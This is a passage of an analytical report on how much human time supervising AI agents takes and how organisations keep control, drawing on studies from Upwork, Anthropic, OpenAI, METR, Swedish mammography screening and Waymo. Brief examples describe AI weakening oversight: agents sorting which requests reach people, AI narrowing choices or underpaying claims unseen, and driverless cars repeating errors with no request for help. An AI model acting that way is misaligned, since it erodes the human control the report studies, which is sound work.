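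About a quarter of the 48 freelancers chose to use AI themselves. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who had it do whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The figure for whole tasks comes from only a quarter of the AI users, or about three people, and the researchers point out that they may have been less skilled to begin with.

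### Expert feedback to agents

A reviewer can also send work back with comments for the agent to correct. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested this in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), using 322 jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Experts wrote five to 20 criteria for each job, and a job counted as complete only if the work met all the critical and important ones. When an agent failed, an expert explained which criteria it had missed and the agent tried again.

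| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

About one in five failed jobs succeeded after expert feedback. The gains varied widely. Claude's completion rate in data science rose from 64% to 93%, while Gemini's in writing rose only from 4% to 16%. The experts spent about 20 minutes on each round, according to VentureBeat. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that guided runs took 14.5 minutes, against 3.6 for the agent alone. Since 14.5 minutes is less than the experts spent on one round, the run times probably exclude the experts' time.

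These results are less favourable to human review than they look. The researchers didn't give agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. Jobs that had already passed stayed passed, so feedback could only raise the completion rate, and the design leaves out the harm a mistaken reviewer can do. The experts also knew the exact criteria for the next attempt, and all of them had top ratings on the platform. Upwork sells the combination of people and agents, and its *Human+Agent Productivity Index* nevertheless presents the findings as showing that this combination produces the best results.

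In other ways, the test was hard on the agents. They had no web access and few tools, and the comparison favoured people because it included only jobs that freelancers had already completed. But Upwork had picked simple jobs. It acknowledges that such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform.

Yi and colleagues' rule for when to give feedback is another form of the checking rule. Feedback pays when the job is worth more than the extra cost divided by the rise in the success rate. If 20 minutes of an expert's time costs $10 and feedback raises Claude's success rate by 11.5 percentage points, the job has to be worth more than about $87. Nine-tenths of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so feedback would have paid for some and not for others. For the most valuable jobs, the same reasoning favours having a person do the work from the start, if people succeed more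 often than guided agents. Reviewing AI's work may therefore suit decisions of middling importance better than the most important ones.

Newer models have made these completion rates out of date. On the harder freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, all beat every earlier model that the Center for AI Safety had tested. Better agents leave fewer failures for human feedback to fix. If an agent completed 90% of jobs alone and feedback still fixed a fifth of the rest, feedback would raise the completion rate by only two percentage points, and a $10 review would pay for itself only on jobs worth more than $500. The remaining failures might also be harder to fix. But feedback could become more useful if newer agents are better at acting on it, and finding out would require a new test.

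### What people know that AI doesn't

Human review improves accuracy most when the reviewer has relevant facts that the AI lacks. The clinical history is the clearest example, but the AI lacked it because privacy rules and practical difficulties made it hard to use in training. This advantage may disappear where an organisation can give its AI the same facts. It should last longer for things nobody has recorded, such as what a manager learned in a conversation or saw on a visit.

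People also add accuracy when they are better at the task than the AI, as they were with the birds, because they can recognise many of its mistakes. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so an organisation that measured it a year ago should measure it again. Knowing what the work is for may help for longer, since nobody writes down every requirement. In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, two of the three freelancers who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets without being asked, while every agent's version worked only on a laptop.

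Human review is much less likely to help when the reviewer sees the same evidence as the AI and is less accurate. An organisation can check whether this is true of its reviewers by using past cases with known outcomes to compare the AI alone, people alone and people who see the AI's advice. Comparing only people with and without the advice would be misleading, because AI usually improves people's performance even where they make the AI's results worse.

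An organisation may have reasons besides accuracy to keep a person in charge of a decision. A patient may want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and a customer whose insurer refuses a claim may be entitled to put their case to a person. An organisation may also want somebody able to stop a system that starts to fail in a new way, a benefit that tests on past cases can't measure. These can be good reasons to accept somewhat less accurate decisions, but the lost accuracy is then a disadvantage of human control, as is the time reviewers spend.

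## How much human time supervision takes

The examples so far have used invented values for *v*, the human time it takes to supervise the AI. People have started to measure this time in real work, but AI companies collected much of the data, often from their own staff. Few studies separate supervision from everything else people do with AI.

### What to count

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses records of experts doing professional tasks with and without AI. The time recorded with AI covers setting up the task, writing prompts, waiting for the output, and monitoring, reviewing and correcting it. These are sensible things to count in *v*, except that waiting takes up little of the expert's time if they can do other work meanwhile.

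Some of this work only has to be done once. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an AI system for materials research, separates one-time interventions from the oversight that every run needs. The one-time interventions included teaching the system which hardware suited calculations of different sizes and how to avoid disrupting other work on shared processors. If set-up takes 40 hours and each run then needs an hour of oversight, the average is five hours per run after ten runs and 1.4 hours after a hundred. An organisation that measures *v* in its first few weeks with agents will therefore overestimate it, though a new kind of work may need new set-up.

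### Agents waiting for people

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars and interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, this count includes helper agents running within a session, excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that every employee works a 40-hour week.

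This ratio limits how much attention each agent can get. At six to one, agents work 240 hours a week for each employee, so someone who did nothing but direct agents for 40 hours could spend an average of only ten minutes on each hour of agent work. In Anthropic's research organisation, where the ratio was 19 to one, the limit is about three minutes. Employees also go to meetings and do other work, so the true figure is probably lower, unless they work much more than the 40 hours a week assumed in the study.

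Whether ten minutes is a lot depends on what an agent gets done in an hour, which the ratio doesn't measure. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same criticism of a similar OpenAI figure, which counts how long agents run rather than what they discover.

Wilmers and colleagues also found that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Supervision could have taken a much smaller share of people's time, because they can do other work while an agent waits. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, then waits 40 minutes for an employee who spends 38 of them in a meeting and two replying. The agent has spent 80% of the session waiting, but supervising it took the employee two minutes.

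The waiting may not cost the company much either. It pays no wage to an idle agent, which uses little computing power, and an employee who wants more done can open more sessions. If ten sessions each wait 80% of the time, two agents are working on average. Waiting matters more when the result is urgent, when other work depends on it, or when the employee can't keep track of any more sessions. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Without knowing that, nobody can use the 80% to estimate lost output.

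Interruptions from agents also take time, because someone has to work out which requests matter. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who want a juice box opened as urgently as they want help with a bleeding finger. Some employees have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests, which saves attention but also means that software determines which requests reach a person.

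### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produced in a week. Hochstein gives the figures by department.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
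| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The figure of 424 hours is calculated from the measured number of tokens (the fragments of words that a language model produces), assuming that each token equals three-quarters of a word and that people read 250 words a minute. That is about 6.4 million words, and an engineer who read for the whole working week would get through 9% of them.

Nobody needs to read all the output, since much of it is probably explanation or drafts that the agent later replaced, and automatic tests can check some of the code. But checking is slower than reading. If a company lawyer had to check only a tenth of the output, at a fifth of the normal reading speed, it would still take 13 hours a week. The table therefore can't provide a value for *v*, but it does show that people in engineering and finance can't keep control by reading everything. They have to rely on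 tests, samples, summaries or a few chosen decisions.

Reading an agent's output may not be enough to understand it. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, on runs lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. They struggled to see how an agent's results related to their research goals. One kept a file of objectives for the agent to consult at every review, and another had the agent turn its history into a chart with clickable decision points. Such aids take time to make, but they could let a reviewer find an important choice without rereading the whole run.

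At Anthropic, "meta-work", which includes planning and reviewing for other agents, writing reusable instructions, and building dashboards to monitor agents, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. The share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the figure comes from an automatic classifier that read a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. A session can last a minute or an afternoon, so the share of working time could be quite different. The category also leaves out the ordinary prompting and checking people do while an agent works. The rise suggests that managing agents is becoming a bigger part of the work, but it doesn't show how many hours this takes.

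### Output per person

Output per person gives a better estimate of *v*. Anthropic's engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) per person as in December 2025. If they worked the same hours and the average commit was worth as much as before, human time per commit fell from 100 to about 20.

If AI costs 5, as in the claims office, the organisation keeps about 79% of the gain, and output per human hour is 5.1 times its old level. The number of commits is measured, but the cost of AI and the constant value of a commit are assumptions. If the average commit became worth only half as much, perhaps because engineers made smaller ones, the true rise in output would be about 2.6-fold, and the share kept would fall to 59%. There is also an error in the other direction, because the remaining 20 includes all the time engineers spend deciding what to build and writing code themselves,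 so supervision alone must take less than that.

Some of the growth might have happened without agents, because Anthropic tripled in size within a year. To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who hadn't, following the same people over time and allowing for changes that affected everyone. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Adopters added much more code after adopting. But engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have started just as they took on a project that needed a lot of code, which would make the effect of agents look larger than it was.

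The study also looked for signs that the extra code was worse. It compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers later deleted or reversed both at similar rates, which suggests that supervision at this pace hasn't let quality collapse. However, one of the main measures is deletion within 90 days, which would miss problems that surface later. People also can't remove faults they don't notice, and they may notice fewer when there is too much code to read.

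More commits also mean more work for whoever reviews them. If engineers used to spend 10% of their week on reviewing colleagues' changes, and each review took as long as before, 5.1 times as many commits would take up 51% of it. Delays can grow much faster than the work. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and a single reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is

*u* / (1 − *u*) × the average time a review takes,

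where *u* is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy half the time keeps each change waiting for as long as one review takes. If the number of changes rises by 80%, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the wait is nine times as long. A team could therefore find that code review holds everything up even though its reviewers still have a tenth of their time free. It could shorten the queue by letting low-risk changes through after automatic tests, but then people would no longer approve everything.

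Anthropic's study is good evidence that a company can run several agents for each employee and produce more per person, but weaker evidence of what other organisations should expect. Anthropic's staff know the technology unusually well and adopt each new model as soon as it is available, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. The company hasn't released the raw data. It sells the product it was studying, and the Guardian reported at the time that it could list on the stock market as soon as November. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it. The company also hired a smaller share of junior engineers over the period, which could leave it with fewer experienced supervisors later.

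### How often agents still need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a similar study of its own researchers, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

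Success doubled, but the share of tasks that needed a person fell only from 77% to 54%, or by less than a third. People also have to check some of the successes, because a finished task and a failed one can look alike. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations, provide a simple way to add this up. An expert reviews the AI's work and does the whole task by hand if the work isn't good enough. The human time per task is then

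*r* + (1 − *p*) · *h*,

where *r* is the time a review takes, *p* is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, and *h* here is the time the task takes by hand.

In GDPval, the tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the AI's work took 109. About 39% of GPT-5's work was good enough. If experts review everything and redo the other 61% themselves, the expected human time is 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes per task, a saving of only 12%. Trying the AI first saves time only if it succeeds more than 27% of the time, because a review takes 27% as long as the task.

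GPT-5 came out in 2025 and better models have replaced it, so it is more useful to consider an AI whose work is always good enough. An organisation that still reviewed everything would spend 109 minutes per task instead of 404. Leaving aside the small cost of running the model, it would keep 73% of the gain from full automation, and output per human hour could rise at most 3.7-fold. A better model would then help only if its work were quicker to check. This estimate combines measured times with a hypothetical perfect AI. The review time may also be too high for ordinary work, since judging an unfamiliar task for a benchmark could take longer than checking a colleague's routine report.

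The same formula gives an estimate of how OpenAI's success rates would affect its researchers' time. OpenAI's figures don't include the length of a review, so the table shows results for two assumed lengths. It also assumes that every task would take a person three hours and that a researcher redoes each failed task from the beginning.

| OpenAI's research tasks | Completed unaided (OpenAI's estimate) | Output per human hour with a 20-minute review (by hand = 1) | Output per human hour with a 60-minute review (by hand = 1) |
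|---|---|---|---|
| All, March | 23% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| All, October | 46% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Checking training runs | 79% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Complex inference code | 25% | 1.2 | 0.9 |

A researcher who needs an hour to review each result would do better to write the inference code by hand, but could get nearly twice as much done by handing the checks on training runs to an agent. People can often reuse part of a failed attempt or send it back with a comment, so the table probably understates the gains. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% also understates the progress.

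OpenAI's figures also cast doubt on the assumption that AI itself costs very little. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but an outside customer wouldn't. In the claims office, a review costing 10 left 89% of the gain when AI cost 5. If AI cost 50, the same review would leave 80%, because the saving before review would be smaller.

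### Timing people with and without AI

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. It randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task and compared completion times. Those times included prompting, reviewing and correcting, whether or not the developers thought of them as supervision. METR (2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI. The uncertainty range was 2% to 39%, according to Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. The developers believed that AI had made them faster.

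For these people and tools, AI saved no time once the human work that came with it was counted. The developers knew their code very well, which made them quick without help, and the tools were far weaker than today's agents. METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025, and Dubach reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown.

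METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably too low. Suppose, for example, a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and 5% on the rest. The average saving would be 27%, but if the developer kept those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be 5%.

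Running agents in parallel also makes a developer's time hard to measure. Someone may spend three minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for an hour, and come back for ten minutes to check the result. The task took 73 minutes from start to finish but only 13 minutes of human time. In a trial, counting all 73 minutes would hide most of the benefit, but counting only the 13 would leave out any loss of concentration from switching between jobs. Anthropic's figures on waiting have the same problem.

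METR's trials compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't isolate the time that human control takes. To measure that, a researcher would have to give similar tasks to agents under different amounts of supervision, then record the human time spent and the errors left in the results. An organisation could do this with low-stakes work by choosing at random which results to review in full.

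Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they reported that AI made them 50% more productive on average. The company acknowledges that METR's participants overestimated how much AI raised their productivity. It also found that completed code changes per engineer per day rose 67% after it adopted Claude Code, its coding agent. This supports the staff's impression that they were producing more, but it doesn't measure how valuable the changes were.

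The survey is more useful for understanding why supervision takes some people much longer than others. Many saved time on tasks they did with AI, but some spent significantly more because they had to fix the AI's code or make sense of code they hadn't written. Anthropic suggests that those who saved time may have chosen tasks they could check quickly. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, though some took this to mean no checking and others allowed for a light check. A later analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this includes other work as well as supervision.

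Anthropic's usage logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 over about six months up to August 2025. It therefore needed input about half as often for the same number of actions. But if an engineer's agents also took five times as many actions in total, they would stop for input two and a half times as often as before, so the engineer could be busier supervising them even though each agent was more independent.

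Averages also don't show which tasks take the most supervision time. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who worked on the employment study, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight more valuable there. Suppose 95 of an office's 100 daily tasks need a one-minute check and five need an hour each. Supervision takes 395 minutes, 300 of them on those five tasks. Halving the time spent on the five hard tasks would save 150 minutes, compared with about 48 for halving the routine checks.

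## When a few human decisions are enough

An office with five difficult tasks among its daily 100 can leave the other 95 to AI, provided that someone or something can tell which five they are. People would then keep the key decisions at little cost. How little depends on the cases that reach a person and on those that should have reached one but didn't. Per case, this kind of control costs

*k* · *d* + *m* · *L*,

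where *k* is the share of cases that go to a person, *d* is the cost of deciding one, *m* is the share that AI should have passed on but got wrong by itself, and *L* is the loss from each of those.

Suppose a claims office refers 5% of claims to handlers, who cost 100 per claim they review, and 1 claim in 1,000 wrongly bypasses them, at a loss of 1,000. Averaged over all claims, control costs 5 per claim in handlers' time and 1 in losses. If 1 claim in 100 wrongly bypasses the handlers, losses rise to 10 per claim, while the cost of handlers stays at 5.

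Four conditions keep the total small. The value of *d* is low when results are easy to check, *m* is low when the system recognises hard cases, and *L* is low when people can undo mistakes. Reorganising the work so that fewer steps need a person can reduce *k*.

### Results a machine can check

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). If 30 agents worked day and night and the researcher worked eight hours a day, the researcher had about 40 seconds for each hour of an agent's work. Anthropic's employees could on average give up to ten minutes to each hour of an agent's work.

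A little human attention can be enough because a program called a proof checker examines every step and accepts the proof only if each one follows from fixed rules. When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, expert referees found a serious gap that took about a year to repair. Someone who relies on a proof checker only has to confirm that the formal statement really is Fermat's theorem and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't. The theorem fits on one line, so this takes about as long for a million-line proof as for a hundred-line one. Liang's model, in which human effort grows with the size of the job, fails in this situation.

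The researcher then keeps control mainly by choosing what to prove. That takes more care when the goal depends on many definitions, because a mistake in one can make a valid proof worthless. Most office work has no exact statement of what a right answer is. A program can confirm that a claim payment adds up and that the policy was in force, but not that the customer's freezer was really full. A firm that relies on these partial checks alone saves on claim handlers but lets more bad decisions through.

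### A second reader for some scans

When no machine can check the result, an organisation can still save time by sending people only the cases that need them. The best evidence comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers, but the radiologists made the decisions.

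| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI therefore found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, AI predictions didn't help radiologists on average. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower with AI to 18% higher. This result narrowly met the trial's main aim, which was to show that AI didn't raise this rate by more than 20%.

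The higher detection rate may overstate the benefit to patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 and 93 respectively were diagnosed between screenings. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the 76 extra cancers found by screening with AI would probably have appeared after the study period or never caused harm. Detecting harmless tumours leads to needless treatment, though finding a dangerous one early can save a life.

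Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If that figure counts readings, radiologists read each scan about 1.12 times on average instead of twice, so about one scan in eight had a second reader. An AI that read every scan alone would remove all of this work, so the trial achieved 44% of the possible saving. The most it could achieve with at least one radiologist reading every scan is 50%.

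Letting the AI clear some scans alone would reduce the workload further. If it had cleared half of all scans, all from the group with a single reader, the workload would have fallen by 69%. But no person would have seen any cancer the AI missed in that half. In the trial, a sorting mistake could mean that a woman's scan didn't get a second reading, but a radiologist still read every scan. The result is therefore good evidence for sharing the work this way and much weaker evidence for removing the radiologist.

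### Choosing which cases to pass on

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for deciding when to remove the person. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and needs an AI with calibrated estimates: of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true, 70% are. If the AI's estimate is *x*, following it gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate answers correctly. To maximise accuracy, the organisation should let the AI decide whenever

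max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*),

and pass the case to a person otherwise.

With this method, an organisation only has to measure *V*. It doesn't have to know why people trust the AI too much or too little, or how hard they try, because *V* already includes the effects of both. It also doesn't have to test every possible division of the work.

To measure *V*, Agarwal and colleagues paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, using GPT-4o's estimates of the chance that each statement was true. When the estimate was 50% (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, while the AI did no better than chance. When the estimate was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done better to follow the AI. They did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. In a second experiment, 2,000 people tried several arrangements.

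| Who decides | Correct answers | Human time per statement, averaged over all statements (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI cut human time by more than half and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, compared with having people decide everything with AI help. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so choosing who decides mattered much more than showing people the AI's advice.

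For every 1,000 statements, the arrangement in the last row produces 16 more right answers than full automation and takes about 5.6 hours of human work, or 21 minutes per additional right answer. That might be too long to spend on a trivial fact, but it would be a short time to spend on a decision about someone's medical treatment.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what the results would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The share of statements that people should keep fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and leaving those to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Having people decide everything would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model as the participants responded to GPT-4o in 2024. The participants were members of the public, and experts might keep an advantage over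 the AI on more cases.

The method finds cases where a person is more likely than the AI to be right, and these aren't necessarily the key decisions. An AI that is 95% confident in refusing a claim will be wrong one time in 20, yet the rule leaves the refusal to the AI if a handler would be wrong more often. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an organisation can use goals other than accuracy. For example, it could count a wrongful refusal as ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. It could also send every possible rejection to an experienced handler, however confident the AI is, as Allianz does with spoiled-food claims. That rule is simple and doesn't depend on the AI's confidence being accurate.

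### Keeping the decision and automating the interview

An organisation can also leave every decision to people and automate the work that leads up to it. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm by randomly assigning applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. In both groups, human recruiters then evaluated the interview and decided whom to hire.

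According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, the firm received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers 53,660 of them. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The numbers who started work and who stayed at least a month both rose by 18%, so a new employee was about as likely as before to stay a month, but the firm hired more people who stayed that long from the same number of applicants. Jabarian and Henkel found no fall in the productivity of those it hired.

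They attribute the result to better information. The AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still adapted to each applicant, and they drew out more information relevant to hiring. The recruiters could therefore make better decisions, a benefit that the formula for the share of the gain kept does not include.

The time saved is less certain. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. At that rate, automating the interview saves recruiters' time only if the interview takes longer than the review used to. If an interview takes 20 minutes and a review normally takes five, automation cuts human time from 25 minutes to ten. If the interview takes five minutes and the review ten, human time rises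 from 15 minutes to 20.

The experiment is strong evidence that a firm can hand over most of a process to AI and still have people make good decisions at the end. But it covered only one recruitment firm and one kind of job. It also had no group in which the AI made the hiring decision, so it doesn't show how much the firm gave up by keeping that decision for people.

### Cars that ask for advice

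A recruiter can take a day to think about an applicant, but a driverless car may need an answer within seconds, and a crash can't be undone. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff respond when a car sends a request for information, rather than watching the cars continuously.

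Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. The fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so remote help took at most 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The fleet was also driving more than four million miles a week. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, each hour of driving took about 3.5 minutes of staff time, or 6% of the time a human driver would need. At that rate, one hour of staff time would support roughly 17 hours of driving. This excludes the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, but most of those jobs exist in an ordinary taxi firm too.

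These figures are among the best real-world evidence that occasional human help can support a very large amount of automated work, but they don't show how often the cars need that help. US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies in 2026, and all of them refused to disclose this, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Remote staff also have less authority under this arrangement than under approval by exception, because the car can reject their advice. This is meant to protect passengers from mistaken or outdated answers, but it doesn't always work. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

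Several companies told Markey's office that cars are often designed to pull over or otherwise make themselves safe when they can't reach remote staff in time. This is a good solution wherever stopping is safe, because it causes a delay instead of a mistake that nobody can undo. A claims system can do the same by holding a payment. But this doesn't help when a car misidentifies a closed lane as open, because nothing triggers a stop or a request for help.

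Waymo's freeway incidents show how serious the consequences of such mistakes can be. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed section of a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California that the order didn't cover. It had already paused freeway rides in May because of problems with construction zones, and had reported more than a dozen earlier incursions.

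Waymo cites an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers, and it said nobody was hurt in the closed section. Despite this good average performance, the freeway service stopped because the DMV was concerned about a particular kind of case that the cars kept getting wrong. A human driver who misreads a closure affects one car, but any car with the same software can repeat the mistake. The loss *L* therefore included the freeway service as well as the danger at each closure. Before the cars return, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

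More remote staff would help little if the cars couldn't detect when they needed help. The decision to take the whole fleet off the freeways did restore human control. Such a decision takes hardly any human time per ride, but it depends on someone noticing a pattern across many rides and having the power to act on it.

### Moving the decision to the right place

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring.

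This evidence is only suggestive. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, from start-ups to law firms and trucking companies, rather than to represent the economy. All were Anthropic's customers. Companies may also have reorganised mainly around the uses that already looked most promising, in which case some of the value attributed to reorganising came from the choice of work.

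Replacing several human approvals with one would probably save time. Suppose an AI agent prepares payments to suppliers in four stages: it collects the invoices, matches them to orders, corrects the supplier records and sends the money. If a person spends five minutes approving each stage, and each request waits two hours for attention, a payment takes 20 minutes of human time and eight hours of waiting. If the firm replaces these approvals with one ten-minute decision just before the money leaves, human time falls to ten minutes, waiting falls to two hours, and the person is interrupted once instead of four times.

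A single human decision at the end comes too late if the agent has already changed a supplier's bank details in the live records. The firm could instead have the agent draft such changes and apply them only once a person approves the payment. Much of the work of reorganising is finding the steps that are hard to reverse and moving them to just after a human decision.

Such redesign costs money before it saves any. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan, in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, advise leaders to choose a small number of high-value workflows because each one demands a substantial investment. If redesigning the payment process costs $200,000 and saves ten minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time per payment, the firm recovers the cost after 20,000 payments. A large company might make that many in a month, but a small one might do better to keep the four approvals or wait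 for a software supplier to redesign the process for many firms at once.

### Small choices that settle a large one

All these arrangements assume that an organisation can separate key decisions from routine work. Critics can object that many small choices, each seemingly too minor for human review, may together determine a key decision before it reaches a person.

Suppose a firm is choosing one of 64 suppliers. An AI narrows the list to two, and a manager picks one. Choosing from 64 takes six halvings, and the AI has made five of them. Measured by entropy, the manager has made a sixth of the decision, although the firm's records show that a person chose the supplier. The manager may also not know that the AI ruled out a better supplier because it read an old price list.

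The job interviews have the same weakness. The recruiters made every hiring decision, but the AI chose the follow-up questions. If it never asked about some relevant experience, the recruiter would have little reason to suspect that the applicant had it.

Small choices can also add up across cases. An insurer whose AI underpays 100,000 simple claims by $5 each keeps half a million dollars that belongs to its customers. In this example, nobody chose a policy of underpaying customers, which is a key decision even though no single payment is.

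Defenders of supervised automation can reply that people don't have to review every small choice to control the overall result. They can set the criteria before the AI starts. For example, a manager who specifies what can disqualify a supplier has already made much of the decision. People can also examine the original evidence. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist looked at the scan itself, so the AI's sorting couldn't hide a tumour from every human reader. But criteria set in advance miss whatever nobody foresaw, and going back to the evidence takes time.

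Sampling what the AI rejected can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, and it takes much less time than reviewing everything. Suppose a tenth of the rejected suppliers are better than both finalists, and the manager looks at three randomly chosen rejected suppliers for each purchase. The chance of seeing a better one is only 27% for a single purchase, but above 99% over 20 purchases. The manager examines five suppliers each time instead of two, which is still less than a tenth of the original 64. Similarly, the insurer could catch its underpayments by having handlers independently work out a random sample of claims and comparing the totals.

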